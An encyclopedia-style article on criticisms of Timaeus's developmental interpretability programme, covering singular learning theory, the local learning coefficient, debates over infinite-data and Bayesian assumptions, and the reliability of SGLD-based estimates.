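# Criticisms of Timaeus's developmental interpretability and its learning coefficient methods

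## What Timaeus proposed and what the learning coefficient measures

Timaeus was a nonprofit that worked on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, from 2023 until it became part of a larger organisation in 2026. Its researchers based their work on singular learning theory (SLT), Sumio Watanabe's theory of Bayesian learning for models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings give the same function. They drew two things from SLT: a measurement called the local learning coefficient, and a research programme called developmental interpretability, which is the attempt to understand a network by detecting and explaining the stages in which its internal structure forms during training. Critics have questioned whether SLT describes networks as engineers train them in practice, and whether the local learning coefficient is reliable enough to build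 on.

### From Timaeus to Resolution

Daniel Murfet, a mathematician then at the University of Melbourne, established the research agenda, and Jesse Hoogland was on the core team that pursued it. Timaeus started in October 2023 with four people and a budget of $145,000. By the time it reviewed its first full year, it had eight people and about $2.5 million in funding for 2025. A later request for $670,000 on the crowdfunding site Manifund raised $80,680, according to Manifund's *Final update and close-out (August 2026)* (2026), and grants from the UK AI Security Institute, the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving and SFF covered the rest of its operating costs.

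In June 2026 the team joined with researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute to form a new nonprofit, now called Resolution. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, leads research at Resolution. The launch announcement lists Murfet and Hoogland among the founding team and sets a target of 40 to 80 staff within two years. SLT is one of several lines of work there, along with game theory and scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems as they grow more capable than their supervisors).

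The organisation launched as Sequent and renamed itself Resolution two weeks later, after learning that a formal verification startup was already using the first name. The new name refers partly to the resolution of singularities, a technique in algebraic geometry for rewriting a singular shape in a form that is easier to analyse. Watanabe's theory depends on this technique. The funding came in July. Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs, with Coefficient Giving as the sole funder at first. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) reported that the funder's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet".

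### The chain of claims

The programme began from the observation that some of a network's abilities appear abruptly during training, after long stretches in which little seems to happen. A favourite example was the induction head, a component of language models that finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and continues it the same way. Researchers had seen induction heads form within a short window of training, together with a visible bump in the loss, which measures how badly the network predicts.

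Timaeus's founders generalised from such cases. They first claimed that much of a network's internal structure forms in transitions of this kind, though they never claimed that all of it does. In 2023 their working hypothesis was that enough structure forms in transitions to make them a sensible way to organise the study of networks, and testing this was one of their immediate priorities. By early 2024 Timaeus had begun using the term "developmental stages", borrowed from biology, and expected enough important structure to form in discrete stages for the approach to be viable.

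The second claim was that a network that changes how it solves its task should also move to a differently shaped part of the loss landscape, where height represents the loss at each possible parameter setting. A transition would therefore change the local geometry, even when the loss curve shows little. The third claim was that the local learning coefficient measures a relevant feature of that geometry, so tracking it through training should reveal when a transition happens.

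The last step was the one that mattered for safety, because evaluators who knew when structure forms would know when and where to look inside a network. In the best case, developers could intervene before a dangerous capability or misaligned value formed, or abort the training run. Most interpretability research studies networks after training, when it is too late to prevent these problems from forming.

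*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025), a later statement of the programme, puts less weight on abrupt changes. It describes a sequence from patterns in the data, through the geometry of the loss and the course of training, to the model's internal structure and so to its behaviour in new situations. It argues that most current alignment methods act on the data to get the right behaviour, and that nobody understands the steps in between well enough to be sure of the result.

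### Volume near a minimum

Classical statistics mostly deals with models in which any change to the parameters changes the predictions. Neural networks are different. In a common type of network, one can double the weights going into a neuron and halve the weights coming out without changing the function. Symmetries like this exist throughout the parameter space and are of limited interest. In episode 31 of the AXRP podcast, which was devoted to SLT, Murfet stressed to Filan that the parameters can also vary freely in other directions, which differ from place to place because they depend on the kind of solution. A point in parameter space is degenerate if the loss is flatter than a quadratic bowl in some directions.

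The local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, puts a number on this. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it by volume. Take a minimum of the loss and a small tolerance ε, and collect all the nearby parameter settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than ε. Call their volume V(ε). As the tolerance shrinks, so does the volume, and the LLC is the exponent that says how fast:

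V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

(In some cases a power of log ε multiplies the right-hand side, but λ remains the exponent of ε.)

A lower LLC means a more degenerate minimum, as an example with a single parameter w shows. If the loss is w², it stays below ε as long as w lies between −√ε and √ε, an interval of length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. At a tolerance of ε = 0.0001, the second interval is ten times as wide as the first (0.2 versus 0.02), and this ratio grows as the tolerance falls.

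At an ordinary minimum in d dimensions, the loss rises quadratically in every direction, so the low-loss region is an ellipsoid whose width in each direction is proportional to √ε. Its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), which gives λ = d/2. The steepness of the minimum affects only the constant factor in the volume, so the LLC is the same at every such minimum, half the number of parameters.

Degeneracy lowers the local learning coefficient (LLC). In Murfet's example from the interview, a model has ten parameters, but its loss is a sum of only eight squares, so two parameters can vary freely. The LLC is then 8/2 = 4, whereas an ordinary minimum in ten dimensions would have an LLC of 5. Counting free directions doesn't capture every kind of flatness. For the two-parameter loss w₁²w₂⁴, Lau and colleagues give an LLC of 1/4 at the origin, compared with 1 for an ordinary two-dimensional bowl.

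Timaeus treats the LLC (λ) as a measure of complexity because it is roughly the number of extra bits needed to halve an already small error in specifying a parameter setting. A solution with a low LLC therefore needs less precision. The LLC depends on the data as well as the network, since the data determine the loss.

### Free energy and the posterior's jumps

SLT is a theory of Bayesian learning, which differs from the way engineers train networks. A Bayesian learner keeps a probability distribution over all parameter settings, called the posterior, rather than settling on one, and updates it as examples arrive. After n examples, the weight on a setting w is proportional to its prior probability times exp(−nLₙ(w)), where Lₙ(w) is the average loss on those examples. The free energy, F, of a region of parameter space is the negative logarithm of the total weight in that region, so the region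 with the lowest free energy has the most probability.

Watanabe's central result is a formula for F when n is large. With the smaller terms dropped, it reads

F = nL + λ log n

where L is the lowest loss in the region, λ is the LLC at that minimum and the logarithm is natural. A rough argument shows where the second term comes from. Settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n contribute almost nothing, because the exponential suppresses them. What counts is the volume within a tolerance of about 1/n, which is proportional to n^(−λ), and the negative logarithm of that is λ log n.

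The first term penalises inaccuracy and grows in proportion to the data, while the second penalises complexity and grows far more slowly. Suppose a network has two candidate regions. Region A is a crude but simple solution, with loss 0.10 and λ = 10. Region B has half the loss (0.05) but four times the complexity (λ = 40).

| Examples (n) | F of region A | F of region B | Region with more probability |
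|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 + 69 = 169 | 50 + 276 = 326 | A |
| 5,000 | 500 + 85 = 585 | 250 + 341 = 591 | A, narrowly |
| 10,000 | 1,000 + 92 = 1,092 | 500 + 368 = 868 | B |

The two are equal when 0.05n = 30 log n, which happens near n = 5,100. The switch is quick because probability depends exponentially on free energy. Over the 200 examples centered on the crossing, the odds go from about 80 to 1 for A to about 80 to 1 for B. This shift of the posterior from one region of parameters to another as the amount of data grows is called a Bayesian phase transition. In the classical setting, the posterior only tightens around the best parameter.

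Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues apply the same comparison to safety. Here A is a simple but misaligned solution, and B is the more complex one that the designers wanted. B fits the data better, but with too few examples the posterior concentrates on A.

Such jumps happen in at least one small network. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) studied a model that compresses six inputs into two numbers and then tries to reconstruct them. Its solutions look like regular polygons when the weights are plotted. The pentagon has a loss of about 0.069 and an LLC of 7, while the hexagon has a loss of about 0.048 and an LLC of 8.5. According to the free energy formula, the change from pentagon to hexagon should happen at roughly n = 600. The researchers sampled the posterior directly and saw the change between 600 and 700.

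### Transitions during training

Researchers in the programme were first interested in a different kind of transition, the dynamical transition, which is a rapid change in a network during training by gradient descent, whatever its cause. In the polygon model, the loss plateaus while the network stays near one configuration, then drops as the network moves to another.

A dynamical transition and a Bayesian one need not coincide. A Bayesian transition is a change in the posterior distribution over all parameter settings as the number of examples increases. Gradient descent instead moves a single network over a loss landscape that may not change at all. The posterior can shift its weight between two regions however far apart they are, but a network in training has to travel from one to the other, and a region of high loss between them may stop it. In Chen and colleagues' own model, the change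 from pentagon to hexagon was clear in the posterior but never appeared in their training runs.

They proposed a looser connection, which they named the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. It holds that whenever training takes a network from one configuration to another, a Bayesian transition between the same two should exist at some amount of data. Training already lowers the loss, so the main thing that could rule out such a Bayesian transition is an LLC that fails to rise. Replying to a sceptical reader of Timaeus's launch announcement, Murfet wrote that the hypothesis would be hard to prove for realistic networks, but that one can estimate the LLC before and after a transition and see which is higher.

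Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC in networks too large for exact calculation using stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). This sampler starts at the trained network and takes noisy gradient steps while a restoring pull keeps it nearby. The LLC estimate is the average rise in loss over the points it visits, scaled by a constant. If the loss surface around the trained network is flat, the loss rises little and the estimate is low.

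When Chen and colleagues tracked these estimates through training, they found "opposing staircases", in which each sudden drop in the loss came with a jump in the estimated LLC, as the hypothesis predicts. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, have since found the same pattern in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards. Their agent had to reach a piece of cheese in a small grid. The cheese lay in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. The agent first learned to drift up and left at random, then to head reliably for the top-left region, and finally to go straight to the cheese. At each change, its shortfall from the best possible reward fell sharply and the LLC estimate rose. Elliott and colleagues also proved a version of the free energy formula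 for reinforcement learning, but the theorem concerns an idealised Bayesian learner. They still describe the link between SLT's phase transitions and the stages of ordinary gradient training as conjectural.

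## Does a theory of infinite data describe trained networks?

The free energy formula describes a Bayesian learner as the amount of data approaches infinity, whereas engineers train networks on finite datasets by gradient descent. The main critics of SLT accept that Watanabe's theorems are correct but dispute how much they explain about networks trained this way.

### Generalisation with limited data

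Joar Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, argued against looking to the infinite-data limit to explain generalisation, a network's ability to predict well on examples it has not seen. His example is a network with 500,000 parameters trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits. Such a network can often fit random labels too, so most of the functions that match its training data would fail on new images, yet training finds one that works.

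It is puzzling that neural networks generalise, because they are trained on little data compared with what they can express. With enough data there is no puzzle, because classical learning theory already guarantees that a learner which minimises its training error over a class of functions with limited capacity ends up close to the best function in that class. Skalse concluded that a theorem about infinite data explains something that was never mysterious.

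SLT also describes how fast a learner's error falls, not just whether learning eventually succeeds. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), an introduction for mathematicians, states that if the model can represent the truth exactly, a Bayesian learner's expected error after n examples is about λ/n. For an ordinary model with d parameters, this is d/(2n). A degenerate model with a million parameters and a λ of 1,000 would therefore have 1/500 of the expected error that counting parameters suggests. But the λ/n law also holds only once n is large enough, and the theorem doesn't specify how large.

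Murfet replied under the post that there were two questions. One is how a model with far more parameters than examples can generalise at all, when classical statistics penalises every parameter. The other is why neural networks in particular generalise on the data people care about. He thought SLT came close to explaining how generalisation is possible, subject to doubts about the infinite-data limit and about Bayesian learning as a stand-in for gradient descent. He conceded that SLT was far from explaining why neural networks in particular generalise. It covers a very broad class of models, and few of its results concerned neural networks specifically.

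Murfet did think SLT had made the problem smaller. A version of Watanabe's error formula reads L₀ + (λ + ν)/n, where L₀ is roughly the loss and ν is the singular fluctuation, another quantity from the theory. Explaining why networks generalise would then mean explaining why L₀, λ and ν are low for networks on natural data. Murfet said he didn't know much about why they are low.

Skalse answered that he could not have described his own criticism better. Murfet also accepted that introductory posts about SLT could mislead readers on this point, and said he had met people who believed the theory had solved the problem. He saw the theory's value in understanding phase transitions and emergent structure, and Skalse also expected it to be useful there.

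This objection does not undermine the core of developmental interpretability, because a measurement can detect a change inside a network without explaining why the network generalises. It applies more strongly to the safety argument of Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, that a network may learn a simple misaligned solution instead of the intended one. "Simple" there means having a low LLC, and no theorem establishes which behaviours have a low LLC in a given network.

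### Does a low coefficient mean a simple function?

Skalse's main evidence that the two can come apart was a model with 15 parameters:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

Suppose the only data point is f(1) = 1. The functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit it. Skalse considered the constant function the simplest, but argued that x⁴ has the lowest LLC because the parameters can move in more directions without changing that function. If so, learning would be biased towards the most complicated of the five.

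Neither he nor Murfet worked out the LLCs in their exchange, and a direct calculation doesn't support the claim. If the data cover enough values of x for the loss to depend on all five coefficients, each coefficient imposes one constraint on the parameters, whatever its value and however many parameters it contains. For example, if a product of five parameters must equal 1, four can take any nonzero values, which determine the fifth. If the product must equal 0, one parameter can be set to zero and the other four can take any values. Five constraints give an LLC of 5/2 at every candidate function.

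At points where several factors vanish together, only the logarithmic factor in the volume changes. This logarithmic factor favours x⁴ over the constant function, but its effect on the free energy grows only as log log n. If the loss depends only on the single data point, the LLC is 1/2 at all five candidates.

A one-parameter model, also not from the exchange, illustrates Skalse's point properly. Let f(x) = (1 − θ³)x², and let the loss be the squared error in the coefficient of x².

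- If the truth is x², the best setting is θ = 0. The loss there is θ⁶, so the LLC is 1/6.
- If the truth is the zero function, the best setting is θ = 1. The loss there is about 9(θ − 1)², so the LLC is 1/2.

By the λ/n law, this learner needs three times as many examples to learn the zero function as to learn x² equally well, although most people would call the zero function simpler. This happens because of the cube in the formula, which the model's designer chose.

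Murfet had granted from the start that such a model must exist. He answered that the LLC measures how hard it is to refine a nearly correct parameter within a given model. It was never meant as an absolute measure such as Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. Skalse agreed, and said this was why the LLC alone can't predict how a learner generalises.

Both sides expected low LLCs to go with simplicity in neural networks in practice. A commenter sketched one reason, using the example of a four-neuron network trying to learn data generated by a three-neuron network. The spare neuron can vary in ways that don't affect the output, which lowers the LLC, so data from a smaller network are easier to learn. Skalse pointed out that this helps only if the world resembles the output of small networks.

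His own explanation was that far more parameter settings produce simple functions than complex ones, and that training roughly samples from the settings that fit the data. Another commenter objected that this argument also fails to single out neural networks, because it applies to almost any model with a short description, including polynomials that generalise badly.

The link between LLC and simplicity is unresolved even for small networks. One of Levine's open problems concerns a network that adds numbers modulo p, keeping only the remainder after division by p. In a known solution, each neuron carries a single wave frequency, which makes the solution easy to read from the weights. Levine asks whether every exact solution with the lowest LLC has this form. The smallest interesting case has p = 5 and nine hidden neurons.

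### Singularities that are only approximate

Watanabe's theorems also require the loss to be analytic, meaning that a power series describes it exactly near every point. Networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, break this condition. Skalse worried about assuming both analyticity and infinite data, though not about analyticity alone, because analytic functions can approximate ReLU closely. His example was the loss min(|x|, |y|), which is zero along two lines that cross at the origin. SLT suggests that the posterior should gather at the crossing, but a random walk at low loss spends most of its time elsewhere.

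Let x and y each run from −1 to 1, and call a point central if both coordinates are within 0.1 of zero. For Skalse's loss, central points make up about 10% of the low-loss area (where the loss is below some tolerance), however small the tolerance. For x²y², an analytic loss that is zero on the same two lines, they make up 42% at a tolerance of one in a million and 69% at one in a trillion. The low-loss area does concentrate around the crossing in the analytic case, but slowly. Since n examples correspond to a tolerance of about 1/n, reaching 69% would take roughly a trillion examples.

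Dmitry Vaintrob's *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* (2025) makes a broader version of this argument. He accepts that SLT's prediction holds for any fixed network given enough data, but objects that it depends on exact singularities. Almost any small change to the loss turns a degenerate minimum into an ordinary quadratic one, except in the directions that the architecture's symmetries keep flat. Such changes are hard to avoid because a network usually only approximates the neat solution that a theorist has in mind.

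The one-parameter loss w⁴ + 0.001w² illustrates the problem. The w⁴ term alone would give an LLC of 1/4. The w² term has a small coefficient, but it is the larger term when w is close enough to zero, so the true LLC is 1/2.

| Loss tolerance | Width of the low-loss interval | Apparent LLC at that tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.050 | 0.36 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.0063 | 0.50 |

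A learner with far fewer than a million examples would behave as if the LLC were 1/4, so the theorem's value of 1/2, though correct, would not describe its behavior. With many parameters, a learner can need many more examples before the theorem's prediction holds. According to Vaintrob, the number needed to guarantee SLT's prediction is, in the worst case, exponential in some power of the number of parameters.

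He admits that worst cases prove little, since many theories work with far less data than their guarantees require. He therefore bases his case on two examples where he thinks SLT's predictions actually fail.

The first is modular addition. Physicists have analysed a Bayesian version of this task with mean-field theory, a technique for systems with many interacting parts, and experiments confirmed their predictions. In their account, each neuron's weights behave like a random draw from a fixed distribution, and the neurons together determine the leading part of the free energy, rather than the region around a single singular point. The coefficient they obtain is a numerical integral and isn't a rational number, whereas SLT's λ always is.

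The other example is the approximation of a large weight matrix by a product of two thinner ones. The answer depends on the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches inputs along its main directions. SLT's formula applies only if the singular values are exactly zero beyond some point and n is much larger than the inverse square of the smallest nonzero one. In trained networks, most singular values follow a power law, in which the i-th value is proportional to i^(−α) with α between about 0.3 and 0.5. At α = 0.4, the thousandth value is still 6% of the first, and the next value is only 0.04% smaller, so there is no natural point at which to start treating them as zero. Vaintrob reports that in this case even the growth rate SLT gives for the free energy is wrong.

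Modular addition is better evidence than the matrix example, because experiments have tested the competing theory on it. Vaintrob left out much of the mathematics for the matrix example and named some ways it might mislead. For instance, the singular values outside the power law might matter most, or factorising one matrix might be a poor model of learning in general.

In his earlier exchange with Skalse, Murfet called the infinite-data limit one of the main open questions about SLT and said that only experiments could settle whether it is a good approximation. The free energy formula had worked surprisingly well with little data in Chen and colleagues' polygon model. But that model has only 18 parameters, and the problem gets worse as the number of parameters grows, so the result doesn't show that the formula works for large networks. Murfet left open whether it remains useful for language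 models.

Other theories of deep learning rely on limits too. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) describe a large body of work that takes a network's width to infinity, which suits systems with many parameters better than SLT's limit does. Some of this work has practical uses, such as choosing a learning rate on a small network and transferring it to a large one. They acknowledge that the infinite-width theory doesn't fully explain why this works at realistic widths. They think SLT has the same goal as their own approach but uses different tools.

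Vaintrob thinks highly of the experiments that the SLT community has produced. He cites work by Timaeus on susceptibilities, which measure how part of a network responds to a small change in the data, and his own paper with Nina Panickssery. They found that the LLC estimate tracks the difference between networks that learn a general rule for modular addition and networks that memorise. In his view these are thermodynamic measurements, like the heat capacity of a gas, and they are informative whether or not any singularity lies behind them. The example above fits this view. A measurement of w⁴ + 0.001w² at a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ gives 0.26, which describes the volume at that scale correctly even though it isn't the LLC. (Whether the sampler measures such volumes accurately is a separate problem.)

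Vaintrob seems to have become more sceptical over time. An earlier comment under Skalse's post is probably his, since it mentions joint work with Nina Rimsky (Panickssery's earlier name). The commenter thought realistic networks were close enough to the large-sample limit for approximate singularities to show up in measurements, and was more concerned about the difference between sampling and gradient descent.

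### Gradient descent and Bayesian sampling

Exact Bayesian learning takes too much computation for large networks, so even a perfect theory of the posterior would need a further argument connecting it to gradient descent. Skalse considered this a minor problem because, he argued, gradient descent roughly resembles random sampling from the parameter settings that fit the data. Murfet was defending SLT, but he saw a larger gap between gradient descent and Bayesian learning than Skalse did.

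The commenter, probably Vaintrob, pointed to networks that memorise modular addition when a general solution is available, and argued that explaining this requires distinguishing gradient descent from sampling. Skalse replied that the memorising solution also has some posterior probability, so a Bayesian learner would occasionally find it too. Settling this would require comparing how often gradient descent and sampling each find the memorising solution.

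Readers of *My impression of singular learning theory*, a 2023 forum post, raised a more specific doubt. One of them understood why gradient descent would favour broad, flat basins, but saw no mechanism that would draw it to the singular points where such basins meet. A theorem in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, August 2026) suggests such a mechanism. It concerns Langevin dynamics, an idealised form of gradient descent with random noise, in the limit of a small learning rate.

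One case of his two-parameter example, with loss x⁴y², shows the mechanism. The loss is zero on the line x = 0, where the LLC is 1/4, and on the line y = 0, where the LLC is 1/2 except at the crossing. Suppose the process starts on y = 0, away from the crossing. The gradient is zero there, but noise keeps moving the process slightly off the line, and the gradient that pushes it back also pushes it a little towards x = 0. On average this produces a drift of strength 2/|x|, which becomes arbitrarily strong near the crossing. The process reaches the line x = 0 and stays there, at the lower LLC.

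Larsson's general result divides the zero-loss set into layers by their LLC and multiplicity, which is one more than the power of the logarithm in the volume formula. The result suggests that the process moves to more and more singular layers until it reaches the most singular one accessible from its starting point.

Larsson states several limits of the theorem. It identifies a candidate for the limiting motion on each layer, but doesn't prove that the process converges to it or join the layers into one continuous motion. It assumes the noise is equally strong in every direction, which isn't generally true in ordinary training. The loss must be analytic, so the theorem doesn't cover ReLU networks. The theorem concerns singularities of the loss on a fixed training set, whereas Watanabe's theory concerns the loss on the whole data distribution, and connecting the two is an open problem. Vaintrob's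 objection also applies here, because the motion takes place where the loss is exactly at its minimum. Larsson leaves open whether something similar happens among parameter settings where the loss is only close to its minimum.

The theorem also describes movement at constant loss, while the stages studied in developmental interpretability usually involve a falling loss. Levine has posed this case as an open problem called "Opposing staircases", named after the pattern that Chen and colleagues observed. The problem concerns deep linear networks, which multiply weight matrices together without any nonlinearity. If its starting weights are small and suitably aligned, such a network learns the strongest patterns in its data first, and its loss can fall in steps. Between steps, the network stays near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss still decreases in some directions.

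The LLC is undefined at a saddle. Its definition requires the volume of nearby settings with lower or barely higher loss to shrink to zero, which doesn't happen at a saddle. Levine therefore asks for a replacement, perhaps one that counts the settings whose loss is within ε of the saddle's in either direction. The next task is to prove or refute that this quantity rises at each step as the loss falls. So far, rising LLC estimates on plateaus of this kind are empirical observations that no theorem supports.

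AI has made work on such problems faster. In October 2026 Resolution published a formal proof, in the proof-checking language Lean, of the resolution of singularities, the theorem on which Watanabe's theory depends. According to *Import AI 478* (Clark, 2026), AI agents wrote about 600,000 lines in roughly a week, at an estimated cost of $135,000. Resolution has already used the result to extend parts of SLT, and hopes to automate more of the theory, including its account of sampling. The proof verifies mathematics that Skalse and Vaintrob never disputed. Experiments are still needed to determine whether real networks have enough data, and singularities close enough to exact, for the theory to describe them.

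## How reliable are estimates of the learning coefficient?

Nobody knows how to compute the exact local learning coefficient of an ordinary trained network, so researchers rely on estimates. An estimate can be wrong because the sampler explores the nearby parameters poorly, or because the network was not at a minimum of the loss. It also depends on settings that researchers choose by hand.

### The estimator step by step

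Lau and colleagues run SGLD from the trained weights, w*, computing each gradient on a random batch of examples. They discard the early steps, average the loss over the rest, subtract the loss at w* and multiply by nβ:

λ̂ = nβ × (average sampled loss − loss at w*)

Here λ̂ is the LLC estimate, n is the number of examples and β is the inverse temperature. The product nβ also multiplies the gradient in each step, so a higher value keeps the sampler in regions of lower loss. The localization strength, γ, multiplies the pull that holds the sampler near w*.

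Multiplying the average rise in loss by nβ gives the exponent λ. Without the pull, the sampler visits a setting whose loss is K above the minimum with probability proportional to exp(−nβK). The volume of settings with a rise below K grows as K^λ, so the average rise is λ/(nβ). This average is 1/(2nβ) for the loss w² and 1/(4nβ) for w⁴, so the estimates are 1/2 and 1/4, which match the volume formula.

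The pull changes the result. Suppose that the loss in one direction is aw²/2, where a is the curvature. That direction should add 1/2 to the LLC, but with the pull it adds

½ × nβa / (nβa + γ)

A direction counts in full if its curvature is much larger than γ/(nβ), and counts half if its curvature equals γ/(nβ). If its curvature is well below that, the estimator treats it as flat.

### What goes wrong when the settings are bad

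Lau and colleagues consider the step size the most important setting. If it is too small, the estimate is usually too low because the sampler has not spread out by the end of the run. Too large a step causes numerical errors that make the estimate too high or make the run diverge. To check the step size, they calculate how often an exact sampler would accept the proposed steps, and they recommend an average acceptance rate between 0.9 and 0.95. Too short a run also causes an underestimate. The sampled loss should rise and then level off, and even a slow upward slope at the end can mean the estimate is far too low.

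Small steps can also cause an overestimate. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, tested the loss u²v² with the true minimum loss supplied. A perfect sampler would have given an estimate of about 0.43 at Cai's settings. The run with the smallest steps gave 3.3 because it started slightly away from the minimum and did not have time to get closer to it.

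Weak localization lets the sampler move to a region with lower loss than w*, which makes the estimate negative. A negative LLC is meaningless because it would imply that the low-loss volume grows as the tolerance shrinks. With very strong localization, the localization term outweighs the gradient and the samples no longer reflect the local geometry. When runs go wrong, Lau and colleagues suggest keeping the localization strength γ between 1 and 10 and using smaller steps and longer runs.

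The batch size determines how noisy each gradient is. Small batches make sampling computationally practical, but they remove the formal guarantee that the samples are unbiased. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) compared SGLD using batches of 32 with an established sampler that uses the whole dataset at every step. On a small ReLU network, with datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples, the two gave nearly identical estimates.

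Batch noise does more harm in the starting loss, because the estimator subtracts that number once and multiplies any error in it by nβ. In one of Cai's toy tests, the true LLC was 1/2 and nβ was 10,000. Using the lowest noisy loss from the run as the baseline gave an estimate of 11, even though the baseline was off by only about 0.001.

The inverse temperature is the least understood setting. Watanabe's theorem uses β = 1/log n. In principle other values should work too, since the factor nβ in the formula compensates for them, but in practice the estimates change. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) measured the Pythia language models and found the theorem's value too small for stable estimates. They cite a proof that temperature controls the resolution at which the estimate measures the loss landscape. This fits the earlier example of w⁴ + 0.001w²,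 whose apparent LLC is 1/4 at a coarse scale and 1/2 at a fine one.

The programme's own papers use very different settings:

| Study and network | γ | nβ | Steps per run | Batch size | Curvature that counts half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lau and colleagues, deep linear networks of 100 million parameters | 1 | about 72,000 | 50,000 | 500 | 0.000014 |
| Lau and colleagues, ResNet18 image classifier | 1 | about 4,600 | 2,500–3,000 | 2,048 | 0.0002 |
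| Urdshals and colleagues, Pythia language models | 300 | 30 | 100–200 | 32 | 10 |

The last column is γ/(nβ), from the formula above. A direction with a curvature of 0.1 would count almost fully toward the estimate under the settings in the first two rows and hardly at all under those in the third. Readers therefore can't tell which network is more complex by comparing an estimate of 200 from one study with an estimate of 400 from another. The settings don't have to match, because the networks differ in size, architecture and the scale of their weights, and Lau and colleagues advise tuning the settings separately for each model size.

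### Checks against known answers

Deep linear networks are the most realistic networks on which estimates can be checked, using a formula that Miki Aoyagi published in 2024. Furman and Lau reported tests, which also appear in Lau and colleagues' paper, on randomly generated networks with about 1,000 to 100 million parameters. The estimates stayed close to the theoretical values across this range, and also when the researchers first trained the network by gradient descent instead of starting from an exact solution. Some runs diverged, and the largest size class had only 54 runs, compared with about 100 for most of the others.

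This test was flawed because Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest LLC among all of a network's exact solutions, while the researchers measured the LLC at a randomly chosen one, where it could be higher. They expected the difference to be small but did not know whether it was.

Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, fixed this by generating two kinds of solutions whose own LLC they could calculate. "Special" solutions are the most degenerate, and Aoyagi's formula applies to them directly. The researchers tested these in networks of roughly 100,000 to 100 million parameters. "Generic" solutions are usually less degenerate. Calculating their LLC requires solving a series of integer optimisation problems, which limited these networks to about 10,000 parameters. For each size class, the researchers generated 100 problems, ran 50,000 steps on each and used only the last tenth of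 those steps.

Hitchcock and Hoogland compared five samplers, and each had a step size at which its average error was close to zero. But a significant fraction of plain SGLD's runs diverged at those step sizes, so its low average error leaves out many failures. Two samplers that adapt the step size to each parameter were the most reliable at special solutions. Hitchcock and Hoogland recommend one of these, RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD, which takes smaller steps for parameters whose recent gradients have been large.

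Furman and Lau had already shown why individual step sizes help. They rescaled neighbouring layers of a ReLU network in opposite directions, which changes neither the function nor the LLC. The estimate stayed the same over eight orders of magnitude of rescaling, as long as they adjusted the step sizes to match. They set those adjustments by hand, whereas RMSProp computes them from the gradients.

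Hitchcock and Hoogland also favor RMSProp because its failures are easier to notice. When its step size is too large, the estimates rise far above d/2, the theoretical maximum for d parameters, and the sampled loss shows large spikes. Plain SGLD can return a plausible but wrong number with no obvious warning. They saw this when they measured single attention heads in a small language model, where RMSProp gave consistent curves over training and SGLD did not. Nobody knows the true values for that model, so the comparison doesn't show that RMSProp's estimates are accurate.

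In these small networks, RMSProp systematically overestimated the LLC at generic solutions, and Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation. Plain SGLD was accurate at generic solutions but underestimated the LLC at special ones. Two samplers that use momentum did best overall. RMSProp's advantage appeared in larger networks, where the researchers could test only special solutions.

Hitchcock and Hoogland also acknowledge that existing theory doesn't explain why any of these samplers work. Proofs that SGLD converges usually assume that the gradient grows at most linearly with distance. In a deep linear network with N layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree 2N, so with two layers the gradient grows as the cube of distance. They prove that the standard assumptions fail for these networks and argue that they probably fail for other degenerate landscapes too. Watanabe's theorem about the estimator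 doesn't strictly apply either, because it requires a bounded region, and the pull towards w* makes distant points unlikely but doesn't exclude them.

Good results on deep linear networks might not carry over to nonlinear ones. In a deep linear network, the LLC is always half the number of independent constraints that a solution must satisfy. Other models can have a lower LLC than this. For example, the loss w⁴ has one constraint but an LLC of 1/4. This benchmark therefore never tests samplers on this kind of flatness. Furman and Lau wrote that checking accuracy on nonlinear networks would require substantial new mathematics.

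### Measuring a network that is still training

The estimator assumes that w* is a local minimum, but developmental interpretability depends on measurements taken during training, when the loss may still slope downhill from w*. Cai worked out the extreme case, in which the loss is linear.

Let g be the gradient, t = nβ and h = 1/√γ, which is the distance the sampler typically strays in each direction under the pull alone. The slope pushes the sampler downhill until the pull balances it, at an average distance of th²‖g‖ from w*. The loss there is lower by th²‖g‖², and multiplying by t gives

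λ̂ = −t²h²‖g‖²

With t = 100, h = 0.1 and a gradient of size 0.05, the sampler settles 0.05 downhill, where the loss is 0.0025 lower. The estimate is therefore −0.25, although the loss landscape has no curvature. Doubling the gradient would make the estimate −1.

Stronger localization or a smaller nβ reduces this error. With the Pythia settings, t²h² is only 3, so a gradient of size 1 would contribute −3 to estimates in the hundreds. But either change also raises γ/(nβ), which makes the estimator miss more of the gently curved directions.

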